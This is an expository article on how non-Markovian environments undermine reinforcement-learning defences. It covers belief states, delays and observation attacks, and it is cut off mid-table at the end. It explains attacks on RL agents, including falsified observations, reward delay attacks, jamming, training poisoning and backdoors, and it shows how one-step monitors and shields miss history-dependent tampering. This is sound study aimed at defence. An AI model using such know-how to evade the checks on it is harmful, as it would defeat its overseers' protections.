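# Non-Markovian environments and the limits of reinforcement-learning defences that assume the Markov property

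## What is the Markov property, and what do defences use it for?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent receives some information about the environment, picks an action and gets back a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Engineers have used the method to train game players, robots and language models, but trained agents can fail badly when somebody tampers with their inputs or surroundings. Researchers have developed many defences against such tampering. Most of them assume the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, the next state and reward do not depend on anything earlier. An environment is non-Markovian when that assumption fails.

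### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an environment with the Markov property is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. The agent may be very unsure what its action will do, but it always knows exactly which state it is in. In symbols, the Markov property is

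Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

An environment has the Markov property if the probability of the next state and reward given the full history equals their probability given only the current state and action. Whether this holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. For a ball in flight, position alone is not enough, because two balls at the same point can be moving in opposite directions. Position and velocity together come much closer to satisfying the property.

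A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. (Kaelbling and her co-authors point out that this equals the expected total reward in a run that has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step.) The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. Under the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

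V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The best value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over all possible next states s′. The value iteration algorithm starts from a rough guess at the values V and repeats this calculation for every state until the values barely change. If no value changes by more than ε in a round, the policy that chooses the best action according to those values falls short of the optimum by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) in any state.

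The equation depends on the Markov property because V(s′) is a single number for each state, however the agent got there. If two routes into the same state led to different futures, one number could not be correct for both.

The Markov property also means that an agent gains nothing from memory in an MDP with discounted rewards and no fixed end. Some policy that looks only at the current state is optimal from every starting point, a result that Kaelbling and colleagues credit to Howard. This result matters a great deal for defences and is the main justification for memoryless policies, which choose the action from the current observation alone (papers often call them "Markovian").

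### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the underlying states still have the Markov property, but the agent cannot see them. It receives observations instead, and an observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A memoryless policy has to do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing at random helps a little because it stops the robot from going round in circles, but the robot needs some memory to act well.

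What it could remember is its history, the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step. A more compact option is the belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given that history. After action a and observation o, the agent updates an old belief b to a new belief b′ as follows:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each possible state after the action, the factor O reweights each probability by how well that state fits the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

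A robot is in a row of four cells, numbered from west to east, with the goal in cell 3. It recognises the goal, but the other three cells look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. The robot starts with a belief of 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4, moves east and does not see the goal. It could now be in cell 1 because it slipped west from cell 2 or slipped into the west wall from cell 1. Each has a weight of 1/3 × 0.1, which gives cell 1 about 0.07 in total. Cells 2 and 4 have 0.3 each. Dividing by the sum of the three weights gives beliefs of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, the beliefs become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so it is now fairly confident that it is in cell 4, even though both observations were the same.

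Once the agent has the correct belief, knowing more about the past doesn't help it predict the future. The belief therefore has the Markov property even though the observations do not, and one can treat the problem as an MDP whose states are beliefs. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) presents this as a way around the "curse of history", the exponential growth in the number of possible history-based policies as the task gets longer. But planning over a continuous space of beliefs is hard in general, and the belief update needs correct versions of T and O. An attacker who tampers with observations makes O wrong, so the update produces confident but false beliefs.

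In practice, most agents use something cruder, such as a frame stack, which gives the policy the last few observations as one input. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes the defaults in the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used set of Atari games. The agent acts once every four frames and receives its last four observations as a stack. The paper argues that these games are really POMDPs and that stacking is a way to cope with partial observability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, calls a finite window the simplest solution and notes that it misses long-range dependencies. The more powerful alternative is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal summary forward from step to step. Unlike a planner that works with beliefs, such a network does not represent uncertainty explicitly, so it typically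 will not plan actions to gather information, such as going to read a sign.

### When everything earlier can matter

The most general case is the non-Markovian decision process. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process in which the next observation and the reward depend on the entire history of observations and actions. In the paper's chatbot example, the right response to a user who types "yes" depends on what the chatbot asked earlier, and so does the user's satisfaction with that response.

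POMDPs are the classic source of this behaviour. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "Markov violation" only for observations that depend on the past. The hidden dynamics may still be Markovian, with noise or a missing sensor making the observations depend on earlier ones. A policy that acts on the latest observation faces much the same problem whether the dynamics or only the observations depend on the past. The difference matters to a designer, because a better sensor can fix the problem if it lies only in the observations.

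Treating the whole history as the state always restores the Markov property, at least formally. The next history is the current one with the latest action, reward and observation added, so it cannot depend on anything the current history leaves out. In *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, Wang and Li (2025) prove that MDPs and non-Markovian decision processes are equivalent in category-theoretic terms, and they use the full history as the state to convert a non-Markovian process into an MDP.

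Treating each full history as a separate state is impractical. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, there are about 2.6 quadrillion possible histories by the tenth observation, even leaving rewards out. A history also never repeats within a run, so the agent has almost no experience of each state to learn from. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap* calls the use of the full sequence "purely a theoretical construct".

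As a practical compromise, Kar and colleagues use an agent state, a summary of limited size that the agent updates from its previous summary, its last action and the new observation. A summary with room for every history would lose nothing, but the hope is that a much smaller one will be enough. A policy that acts on this summary is "Markov" with respect to the summary but still depends on the history of observations, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether an agent has memory.

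### An example: the cue and the door

Suppose a robot sees a cue that is equally likely to be red or blue. It then comes to a door with a button, and the door always looks the same. Pressing the button earns a reward of +1 if the cue was red, but sets off an alarm and earns −1 if it was blue. Not pressing earns 0.

At the door, a memoryless policy has no information about the earlier cue. If it presses the button with probability p, its average reward is p × (½ × 1 − ½ × 1), which is 0 for any p. A learning algorithm that treats "at the door" as a single state has the problem with the Bellman equation described above. Pressing is worth +1 on some runs and −1 on others, and the algorithm averages these to 0, the same value as not pressing. A policy that remembers the cue can press after red and refrain after blue, which earns 0.5 on average. Splitting the state into "at the door after red"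 and "at the door after blue" restores the Markov property.

A stack of two frames would also be enough here. But if there were ten identical stretches of corridor between the cue and the door, a stack of four frames would contain only corridor and door when the robot has to decide.

Now suppose an attacker swaps the cue, so that the robot sees blue when the truth is red and red when the truth is blue. The policy with memory then passes up the reward when the truth is red and sets off the alarm when it is blue, so its average falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The memoryless policy still averages 0, because it never used the cue. If the swap succeeds on only a fraction q of runs, the policy with memory averages 0.5 − q, which is better than the memoryless policy as long as q is less than half.

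| Policy | No attack | Cue always swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0 | 0 |
| Remembers the cue | 0.5 | −0.5 |

### Kinds of attack

Swapping the cue is an attack on observations, one of several ways to interfere with an agent:

- Attacks on observations change what the agent sees and leave the true state of the environment as it is.
- Attacks on actions alter the agent's chosen action before it takes effect.
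- Attacks on dynamics change how the environment responds, for instance by moving the cars around a self-driving vehicle.
- Attacks on rewards falsify the signal from which the agent learns.
- Attacks on training corrupt the agent's data or learning environment, sometimes to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears.

These categories overlap, and surveys divide them differently. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as targets. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, count attacks on actions as attacks on dynamics because, from the agent's side, its actions no longer do what they used to. They leave out rewards because they study the robustness of agents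 that have finished training.

### Three uses of the assumption

Defences use the Markov property in three ways, and a defence can use it in one way without using it in the others.

The first use is in the agent itself, which decides from the current observation. In their survey, Schott and colleagues acknowledge that policies are usually based on the history under partial observability, but for ease of notation they write every policy as a function of the last observation. They add that all the methods they cover extend to full histories. The methods may well do so, but conclusions drawn for memoryless policies do not always hold for policies that use the history. For example, they state that a false observation at one step affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. The cue example shows why this requires a memoryless agent, since the robot has no decision to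 make when it sees the false colour and the damage comes later, at the door.

The second use is in the model of the attacker or of the worst case, which chooses afresh at each step. In Schott and colleagues the attacker acts on the current state, observation and agent's action, with no record of earlier steps. Wu and colleagues give the corresponding equation for robust reinforcement learning, which plans for the worst disturbance δ in an allowed set:

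V(s) = min over δ of the expected value of [ R(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Here the agent's policy chooses a, and the disturbance δ affects which s′ comes next. Because the minimum is inside the recursion, each state gets its own worst disturbance, chosen independently of the others. (The formal condition that permits this is called rectangularity.) In an MDP with a memoryless agent, this simplification does not weaken the attacker as long as the attacker's limits apply to each step separately. With the agent's policy fixed, the attacker faces its own MDP, where memory doesn't help. If the agent has memory, the attacker's best move can depend on what that memory contains. If a real disturbance persists from one step to the next, as a steady wind does, a model that lets it change freely between steps includes sequences that could never happen.

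The third use is in checks that inspect one step at a time. A monitor might score each observation for signs of tampering, or compare each transition with what a model of the environment predicts. A shield, a run-time filter, might look up the current state and block actions judged unsafe under such a model. In an MDP with a known state, a one-step check has all the information there is about what should happen next, but at the door it lacks the earlier cue. Suppose the robot sees a false red cue, presses the button and sets off the alarm. A check that uses only the door, the press and the alarm finds nothing odd, because pressing sets off the alarm half the time. A check that also uses the recorded cue can detect the problem, because pressing after red should never set off the alarm. Even that check comes too late to prevent the alarm, and it misses the opposite swap, because a robot that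 sees a false blue cue leaves the button alone and earns 0, which looks normal.

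## Where do real systems violate the Markov property, and how can one tell?

The coloured cue is an artificial example, but real systems lose information about the past in similar ways. The cause of the loss matters to a defender because different causes need different repairs and allow different attacks.

### Missing variables and missing history

Real systems most often violate the Markov property because nobody measures some variable that affects the future. Two people with diabetes can have the same blood glucose now and very different levels in an hour, depending on what they ate and how much insulin they took earlier. Wang and Li list human physiology, biological systems and materials science among the areas where the Markov assumption fails, along with control systems whose sensors measure only part of the internal state. It also fails in computer networks, where an intruder's progress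 is mostly invisible to the defender. An attacker who can influence an unmeasured variable can do damage that does not show up in the current observation.

Sometimes the sensor measures the right thing, but one reading is not enough to determine the state. A single frame of the video game Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. Stacking frames fixes the problem but gives an attacker more frames to alter. The attacker can change the ball's apparent speed by altering an older frame and leaving the latest one untouched.

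Wear and drift make the same command produce different results over time. If the change depends only on the clock, Wang and Li add the time step to the state, replacing s with (t, s). Wear usually depends on how hard the machine has been used, so the state would need an estimate of the wear itself. Gradual change can also hide an attack. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that disturbs the timing of control messages on an industrial test bed, wearing out equipment slowly enough to evade many intrusion detectors.

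Other agents can make an environment non-Markovian if they learn. An opponent with a fixed, memoryless rule is part of the environment, and the transition probabilities account for its behaviour. A learning opponent reacts differently after each encounter, so the same state and action can lead to one result early on and another later. The state would have to include whatever the opponent has learned, which a hostile opponent has no reason to reveal. A hostile opponent can also behave predictably while the defender trains, then change its behaviour.

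Finally, the reward may depend on past events. A delivery robot might earn a reward at an office door only if it has already collected the coffee. One repair is a reward machine, a small automaton that records which steps of the task are complete and becomes part of the state. An attacker can then target that record, for instance by faking the signal that the robot has the coffee. Many safety rules also depend on past events, which causes problems for shields.

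### How to repair a delay, and what it costs

Delayed observations violate the Markov property, but designers can repair this violation exactly, at least in theory. If each observation arrives five steps late, the agent has no observation of its current state, but it does have the one from five steps ago and a record of its actions since. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a delayed agent in roughly this way. For the first few steps, the agent has only its record of actions, and then the delayed observations start to arrive.

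The repair is to treat the old state and the last five actions together as the new state:

xₜ = (sₜ₋₅, aₜ₋₅, aₜ₋₄, aₜ₋₃, aₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁)

After the agent takes action aₜ, this becomes:

xₜ₊₁ = (sₜ₋₄, aₜ₋₄, aₜ₋₃, aₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The only uncertain entry is sₜ₋₄. Because the underlying environment is an MDP, its probabilities depend only on sₜ₋₅ and aₜ₋₅, and xₜ contains both. The other entries are the old list shifted by one place, with the new action at the end. Given xₜ, earlier history does not change the probabilities, so the Markov property holds again. This assumes that rewards are delayed equally, since a prompt reward would give the agent information about the current state that xₜ lacks. If commands are delayed instead, combining the current state with the list of commands that have not yet taken effect also restores the Markov property.

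Adding the last d actions to the state repairs a delay of d steps, but it multiplies the number of states by |A|ᵈ, where |A| is the number of possible actions. With four actions, a five-step delay gives 4⁵ = 1,024 times as many states, and a ten-step delay gives more than a million times as many. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (2020) describes planning with delayed state observations as exponential in the delay. A neural network does not need a table row for every state, and five past actions add only 20 numbers to its input if each action has its own indicator, but it still has to learn what to do in many more situations.

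Augmenting the state also does not recover lost information. Suppose a robot in a long corridor moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. After five attempted moves east without a new observation, the probability that all five succeeded is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The augmented state gives the robot the correct odds, and the best any policy can do is act on them.

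Variable delays are harder. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) studies delays that can depend on the state and action, and that leave the agent with no new information on some steps. The agent acts on the most recent state it has received and the actions it has taken since. With four possible actions and a delay of zero to five steps, this makes the state space 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 times as large. If the delays follow a pattern, as they do when a network is congested, the state must also include whatever helps predict the next delay.

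The agent must also know how old its observation is, so an attacker can do harm by changing the delay. Suppose a robot designed for a delay of two steps is moving east, one cell per step, and its latest observation puts it in cell 10. It adds two moves and concludes that it is in cell 12. If an attacker has secretly raised the delay to three steps, it is really in cell 13. Its position now depends on a third action that is no longer on the list, so the repaired state lacks the Markov property. Any guarantee that relies on the repair then fails, even though every observation the robot received was genuine.

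### Attacks on timing

Experiments in which an attacker lengthens the observation or action delay of a trained policy are hard to find, although the tools for them exist. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, can delay observations by fractions of a step, delay actions by whole steps and vary how long each command stays in force. It treats these as conditions that an agent may meet after training, with no attacker choosing the worst moment. The closest evidence on attackers manipulating timing comes from attacks on rewards and from jamming.

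Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an attacker has taken over the scheduler, the software that decides when each computation runs. The attacker can read the learner's memory and hold back rewards for up to eight steps, but cannot change their values. The learner plays Pong and Breakout using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each action.

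When the attacker could release stored rewards in any order, the agent failed to learn, scoring close to −21 in Pong, the worst possible result, and close to zero in Breakout. Delaying every reward by eight steps or picking stored rewards at random did about as much damage as a trained attacker. Doubling the maximum delay to 16 steps made the attack only slightly stronger. An agent that had already learned to play also lost its skill when it continued training under attack.

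A constant delay in rewards shows most clearly how delays violate the Markov property. If the delay is eight steps, each reward results from the state and action eight steps earlier, but the learner credits it to the current ones. To the learner, the reward therefore depends on the past, not only on the current state and action.

Sarkar and colleagues then tried a simple defence that uses secure time stamps to reject rewards that arrive out of order. The attacker could still drop or delay rewards, and the agent still scored about −20 in Pong. Checking the order does not stop the learner from pairing rewards with the wrong steps. In principle, the learner could use the time stamps to match rewards to the right steps, which would correct the delays but not recover the dropped rewards.

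Theoretical work supports the idea that matching feedback to what produced it matters more than how late the feedback arrives. In *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026), an adversary chooses how many episodes late each set of losses arrives. The learner still sees its own trajectory on time and knows which losses belong to which episode. The delays can be arbitrarily long, and the algorithm depends only on their total. But this adversary fixes all the delays before learning starts, whereas the attacker in the Atari experiments reacts to the learner.

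Jamming is closer to an attack on observations or actions. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning blocks a controller's signals in three simulations. It crashed a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a two-dimensional quadrotor after an average of 1.14, 0.88 and 0.76 seconds of jamming. The fair way to compare this attacker with continuous jamming from the start is by the amount of jamming needed to crash 95% of runs. For the first two systems, the trained attacker needed 34 and 35 control steps, slightly more than the 30 that sufficed with continuous jamming. For the quadrotor, it needed 31 steps, while continuous jamming needed more than 80. Choosing when to jam therefore helped a great deal in one system out of three. Because the paper tested a classical controller derived from equations, the result shows that timing can matter but does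 not measure how a learned policy would cope.

### Network defence as a worked case

Autonomous network defence combines several of these problems. A program watches a computer network and decides, for example, when to isolate a machine or restore it from a clean copy. An intruder tries to stay hidden and may change tactics, and alerts arrive late or not at all.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), an early study, gave the defender a much easier task in an emulated network with 100 nodes and 172 links. The defender's state had one bit per node for whether it was compromised and one per link for whether it was up. Its detection system caught 90% of compromises. The attacker tried to reach a critical server, knowing only part of the map, either 34 nodes and 46 links or 51 nodes and 80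 links. Without tampering, the trained defender protected the server in both settings, keeping 92 nodes connected when the attacker knew 34 nodes and 82 when it knew 51.

The attacker then interfered with training by making some clean nodes look compromised and some compromised nodes look clean. It had no access to the defender's model, so it trained a substitute on the part of the network it could see. At each step, it used the substitute to find the false readings that made the best action look worst. In the strongest version, it could falsify up to four readings per step, chosen from a list of ten nodes, and the defender lost the server in almost 100% of runs. The attack worked on two learning algorithms and was generally stronger when the attacker could see more of the network.

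Han and colleagues' defence reverses the attacker's calculation. It searches all the nodes for readings that, if flipped, would make the apparent best action look better, and trains on the corrected state. This reduced the share of runs in which the server was compromised to below 30% on average. The defence worked even when the defender misjudged the number of false readings, and it did little harm when there was no attack, but it slowed training considerably. Han and colleagues showed that an attacker with a partial view can still poison training, but left the case of a defender with a partial view for future work.

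More recent research on that problem mostly uses the CAGE challenges, a series of simulated networks for training and comparing defenders. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) formally models the second challenge. The simulated network has only 11 hosts, but the attacker's access to each one, the services running there and the attacker's knowledge of them combine to give about 10³⁹ states. The defender cannot see the attacker's progress and relies on an intrusion detection system.

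The defender's observations violate the Markov property because two different events can produce the same reading. The defender receives "scanned" when the attacker scans a host, and receives it again if the attacker then breaks into that host and the detection system misses it. A memoryless defender has to treat the two readings alike, but one with memory can treat the second as more worrying because attackers scan before they break in.

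Le and Stadler's defender maintains an approximate belief about the current state with a particle filter, which tracks a set of possible states and keeps those that fit the latest observations. It outperformed CARDIFF, the top method on the challenge's leaderboard, and needed fewer training episodes. This is good evidence that maintaining a belief helps, but the model assumes that the attacker follows a fixed strategy that depends only on the current state. If a real attacker behaves differently, the transition probabilities used to compute the belief are wrong.

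The defender in *Ask the Expert* (2026) receives delayed and partial observations based on alerts and network traffic, which show the effects of a break-in but not the attacker's location. The defender faces two scripted attackers, one that heads directly for the operational server and one that sweeps each part of the network first. The same early alerts can therefore require different responses, depending on which attacker is present.

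In *Trident* (2026), an adaptive attacker worsened the returns of four trained defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge by an average of 628% compared with the challenge's default attacker. The decline ranged from 138% for one defender to 930% for another, whose average return fell from −202 to −2,084. These percentages depend on how close to zero each defender's return was against the default attacker, so they are a poor guide to which defender is safest. They also do not separate the effect of hidden information from that of meeting an unfamiliar attacker. Still, good results against a standard attacker are clearly weak evidence of how a defender will do against one that looks for its weaknesses.

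### Testing for a violation

A designer who suspects a violation can look for it in recorded data. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed what they believe was the first valid statistical test of the Markov property for sequential decisions. The test checks whether errors in predicting the future from the present are related to errors in predicting the past from the present. If the property holds, they should be unrelated.

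The test works as follows:

1. Split the recorded runs into groups and draw random pairs of weight vectors, μ and ν. Shi and colleagues used three groups and 100 pairs.
2. For each group, use the other groups to train two predictors. The forward predictor φ̂ estimates a transformed version of the next state from the current state and action, and the backward predictor ψ̂ does the same for the previous state and action.
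3. In the group left out of training, multiply the forward error by the backward error at each step. Writing X for a state and action together, the product is

 [exp(iμᵀSₜ₊₁) − φ̂(μ | Xₜ)] × [exp(iνᵀXₜ₋₁) − ψ̂(ν | Xₜ)]

4. Average the products over all groups and steps. Repeat with future states up to eight steps further on, each predicted from the step just before it.
5. Take the largest average in absolute value, scaled for the amount of data, and compare it with a threshold from simulated random noise. If it is larger, reject the Markov property.

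The exponentials let the test detect dependence of any shape, whereas an ordinary correlation would detect only linear relationships. Multiplying two errors also makes the test more robust, because if the Markov property holds, the expected product is zero as long as either predictor is right.

The same test can estimate how much history an agent needs. The designer tests single observations, then pairs of consecutive observations, then triples, and stops when the test no longer rejects the Markov property. If the test rejects it at every length up to a chosen limit, Shi and colleagues conclude that the system is a POMDP, where in general no fixed number of past observations is enough.

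They applied this to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes, split into one-hour steps. The state contained average glucose, carbohydrates and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The p-values for one to four hours of history were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the Markov property held. With a threshold of 0.01, the procedure stopped at four hours, so the next hour appears to depend on the last four. With a threshold of 0.1, which the team also used in its simulations, the test would have rejected four hours as well.

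The extra history seems to improve decisions. The estimated value of the learned policy rose from −90.82 with one hour of history to −52.57 with four, the best result for any length up to ten hours. This improvement is much more convincing than the difference between four hours and eight (−54.85), which may mean very little with only six patients.

A test like this gives a yes-or-no answer, but most real systems violate the property at least slightly, so it would help to know by how much. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores* (2026) proposes a score for this. Such a score could compare how well a model predicts the next observation with and without the earlier ones. Wang and Li instead provide a method for adding a known amount of history dependence to an ordinary MDP. For example, they replace each state with a combination of current and past states from which an agent with memory can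 recover the original. Since no information is lost, any fall in an agent's performance comes from the need to remember and decode rather than from a harder task.

### What a test can miss

Passing the test does not prove that the Markov property holds. Shi and colleagues also tried it on the Tiger problem, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears the correct side 70% of the time. The tiger never moves, so earlier sounds also help locate it. With a threshold of 0.1, the test detected this violation well over half the time in almost all settings, but it sometimes missed it. It did better with more data and worse with longer histories.

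The procedure can also miss dependence over long gaps. With Shi and colleagues' settings, the first round compares observations at most ten steps apart. If the robot's corridor has ten stretches between the cue and the door, the result of pressing the button arrives twelve steps after the cue. The first round therefore detects no dependence, and the procedure stops with the result that a single observation is enough.

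Data collection matters too. The test's guarantee assumes that a fixed policy chose the actions from the current state alone, so it does not cover data from an agent with memory. A violation in situations that the policy rarely visited will barely show up in the data.

For security, the most serious gap in testing is dependence on history that appears only under attack. Logs from normal operation may show a constant delay and pass every test, but an attacker may later vary that delay. An attacker may also choose each false observation based on its own earlier actions, which creates a dependence on history that the original system did not have. Testing on simulated attacks helps only if they resemble the real one. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one, but it does not show whether the missing history matters for good decisions.

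### What Q-learning learns when the property fails

Suppose the designer ignores the problem and runs ordinary Q-learning on the observations. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(o, a), the value of taking action a after observation o, towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Under standard conditions it still converges, provided that a fixed, memoryless policy collects the data and keeps trying every action. But it converges to the solution of a different problem:

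Q(o, a) = Σₛ w(s | o) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₒ′ P(o′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′) ]

Here w(s | o) is the fraction of visits to observation o in which the hidden state was s. The algorithm in effect solves an MDP that merges states that produce the same observation, weighting each state by how often it occurred during training. The weights, and therefore the final values, depend on the policy that collected the data.

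For example, suppose a robot pulls a left or right lever and then comes to a door that always looks the same. Pressing the button at the door earns +1 after the left lever and −1 after the right, and not pressing earns 0. The best plan is to pull left and press, which does not require memory. If the robot pulls the left lever with probability p during training, the learned value of pressing is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With p = 0.8 this is 0.6, so the robot learns to press. But it gives both levers equal value because they lead to the same observation, so it has no reason to prefer the left one. With p = 0.3 the value of pressing is −0.4, and the robot learns never to press.

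In practice the policy usually changes during training, which changes the weights, so the standard convergence proof no longer applies. The values may converge to different numbers or keep changing. An attacker who can make the robot pull the right lever more often during training can also exploit the weights to stop it from pressing the button, without falsifying any observations or rewards.

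## Why does tampering with observations make memory necessary?

If an attacker falsifies an agent's sensor readings, the agent may need memory even when its environment has the Markov property and its sensors measure the whole state. Two states that require different actions can look the same, and the agent needs earlier evidence to tell them apart. The theory of these attacks first covered agents and attackers without memory, and was extended to those with memory only very recently.

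### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a perturbation set B(s) for each state s, which contains the false observations that an attacker may show there. Each step goes as follows:

1. The environment is in state s, which the attacker knows.
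2. The attacker picks an observation o from B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent picks action a with probability π(a | o).
4. The environment moves on from the true state s, with probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and pays the reward.

The attacker tries to minimise the agent's return. The set B(s) usually contains states close to s, such as every reading within a certain error of the true one. If B(s) contained every state, the observations might give the agent no information.

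Suppose the agent sticks to one memoryless policy π. Its value under the strongest attack satisfies this Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Wu and colleagues' equation for robust reinforcement learning takes the minimum over disturbances that change how the environment responds. An attacker that tampers with observations leaves the environment's response unchanged. In state s, it can only trigger actions that the policy would take on some observation in B(s).

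Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation from any starting guess converges to the right values, because each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. If there are few states, anyone who knows the policy and the environment can therefore calculate exactly how badly the policy does under the worst attack.

### What each side faces when the other stands still

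An attacker facing a fixed memoryless agent has an ordinary MDP to solve. Its states are the true states, its actions are the false observations, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The next state depends only on the current state and the false observation, since the observation determines the probabilities of the agent's actions. The attacker therefore has an optimal attack that needs neither memory nor randomness.

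*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to attacks on states, actions and rewards, alone or in combination. It shows that an attacker who knows the policy and the environment can usually compute its best attack in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker without that knowledge can learn the attack by practising on the agent.

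Now suppose instead that the attacker uses a fixed rule that the agent knows. The agent then faces a POMDP whose observation function is the attacker's rule, so the agent's best policy generally depends on its history. The full SA-MDP is not a POMDP, because its attacker can choose the rule after seeing the agent's policy.

Memory helps when an attacker shows the agent the same observation in states that call for different actions. Not every false observation makes memory useful, though. If the attacker always swaps "left" and "right", an agent that knows this can swap them back.

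### A worked example with three rooms

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an environment of three states, which one can picture as three rooms in a ring. A robot can stay where it is or move on to the next room, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. In room 1 it earns 1 for moving on. In rooms 2 and 3 it earns 1 for staying. Every other choice earns 0, the discount is 0.99, and the attacker can make any room look like any other. (The transitions printed in the paper's appendix contradict its worked values for rooms 2 and 3. The version here matches the values.)

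Without an attacker, the robot should leave room 1 and then stay in room 2. It earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any room. An attacker can reduce this to 0 by showing the robot room 2 when it is in room 1, so that it stays, and room 1 when it is in room 2 or 3, so that it moves on.

The table shows the return from each starting room under the strongest attack. The first four rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two follow from the same equations.

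| Memoryless policy | From room 1 | From room 2 | From room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

Only the policy in the top row uses the observation, so the attacker cannot influence the others. Tossing a fair coin earns at least 50 from every room, and no deterministic memoryless policy can match that. Any such policy that treats two rooms differently drops to 0, and the only others are always staying and always moving on. An agent may therefore need to randomise in an SA-MDP, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

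The example also shows that sometimes no memoryless policy is best from every state. To earn 100 from rooms 2 and 3, the robot has to stay no matter which room it sees, because the attacker could be showing it any of the three. But a robot that always stays earns nothing from room 1, where it could earn 50 by choosing with a coin toss, so the designer has to decide which starting rooms matter more.

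Memory helps if the robot knows where it starts. From room 1, it can earn the full 100 by moving on once and then staying for ever, ignoring everything it sees. It needs to remember only whether it has already moved. A memoryless policy can earn at most about 60.7 from room 1, because the attacker can show "room 1" everywhere. The robot must then stay with the same probability in every room, and the best such probability is about 0.9.

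### When the 2020 assumption is free and when it is not

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker is stationary, deterministic and Markovian, meaning that it always shows the same false observation in a given state, whatever happened before. They leave other attackers to future work.

An attacker facing a memoryless agent doesn't need memory itself unless its limit on tampering applies to the whole run. If it can falsify only ten observations per run, for example, its best choice depends on how many it has left, so it has to keep count.

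If the agent has memory, the Markov assumption can make a defence look much better than it is. McMahan and colleagues point out that the best defence against false observations generally depends on history, and that when it does, so does the attacker's best response. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small game.

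The agent makes two choices. It opens with A or B. (A third option, C, loses 10.) After A, the state is s₂ or s₃ with equal probability, and after B it is s₁ or s₂. The attacker then reports a state. It can tell the truth or report s₁ as s₂, s₂ as s₃, or s₃ as s₁. Finally, the agent chooses A, B or C again and receives the reward shown here:

| True state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
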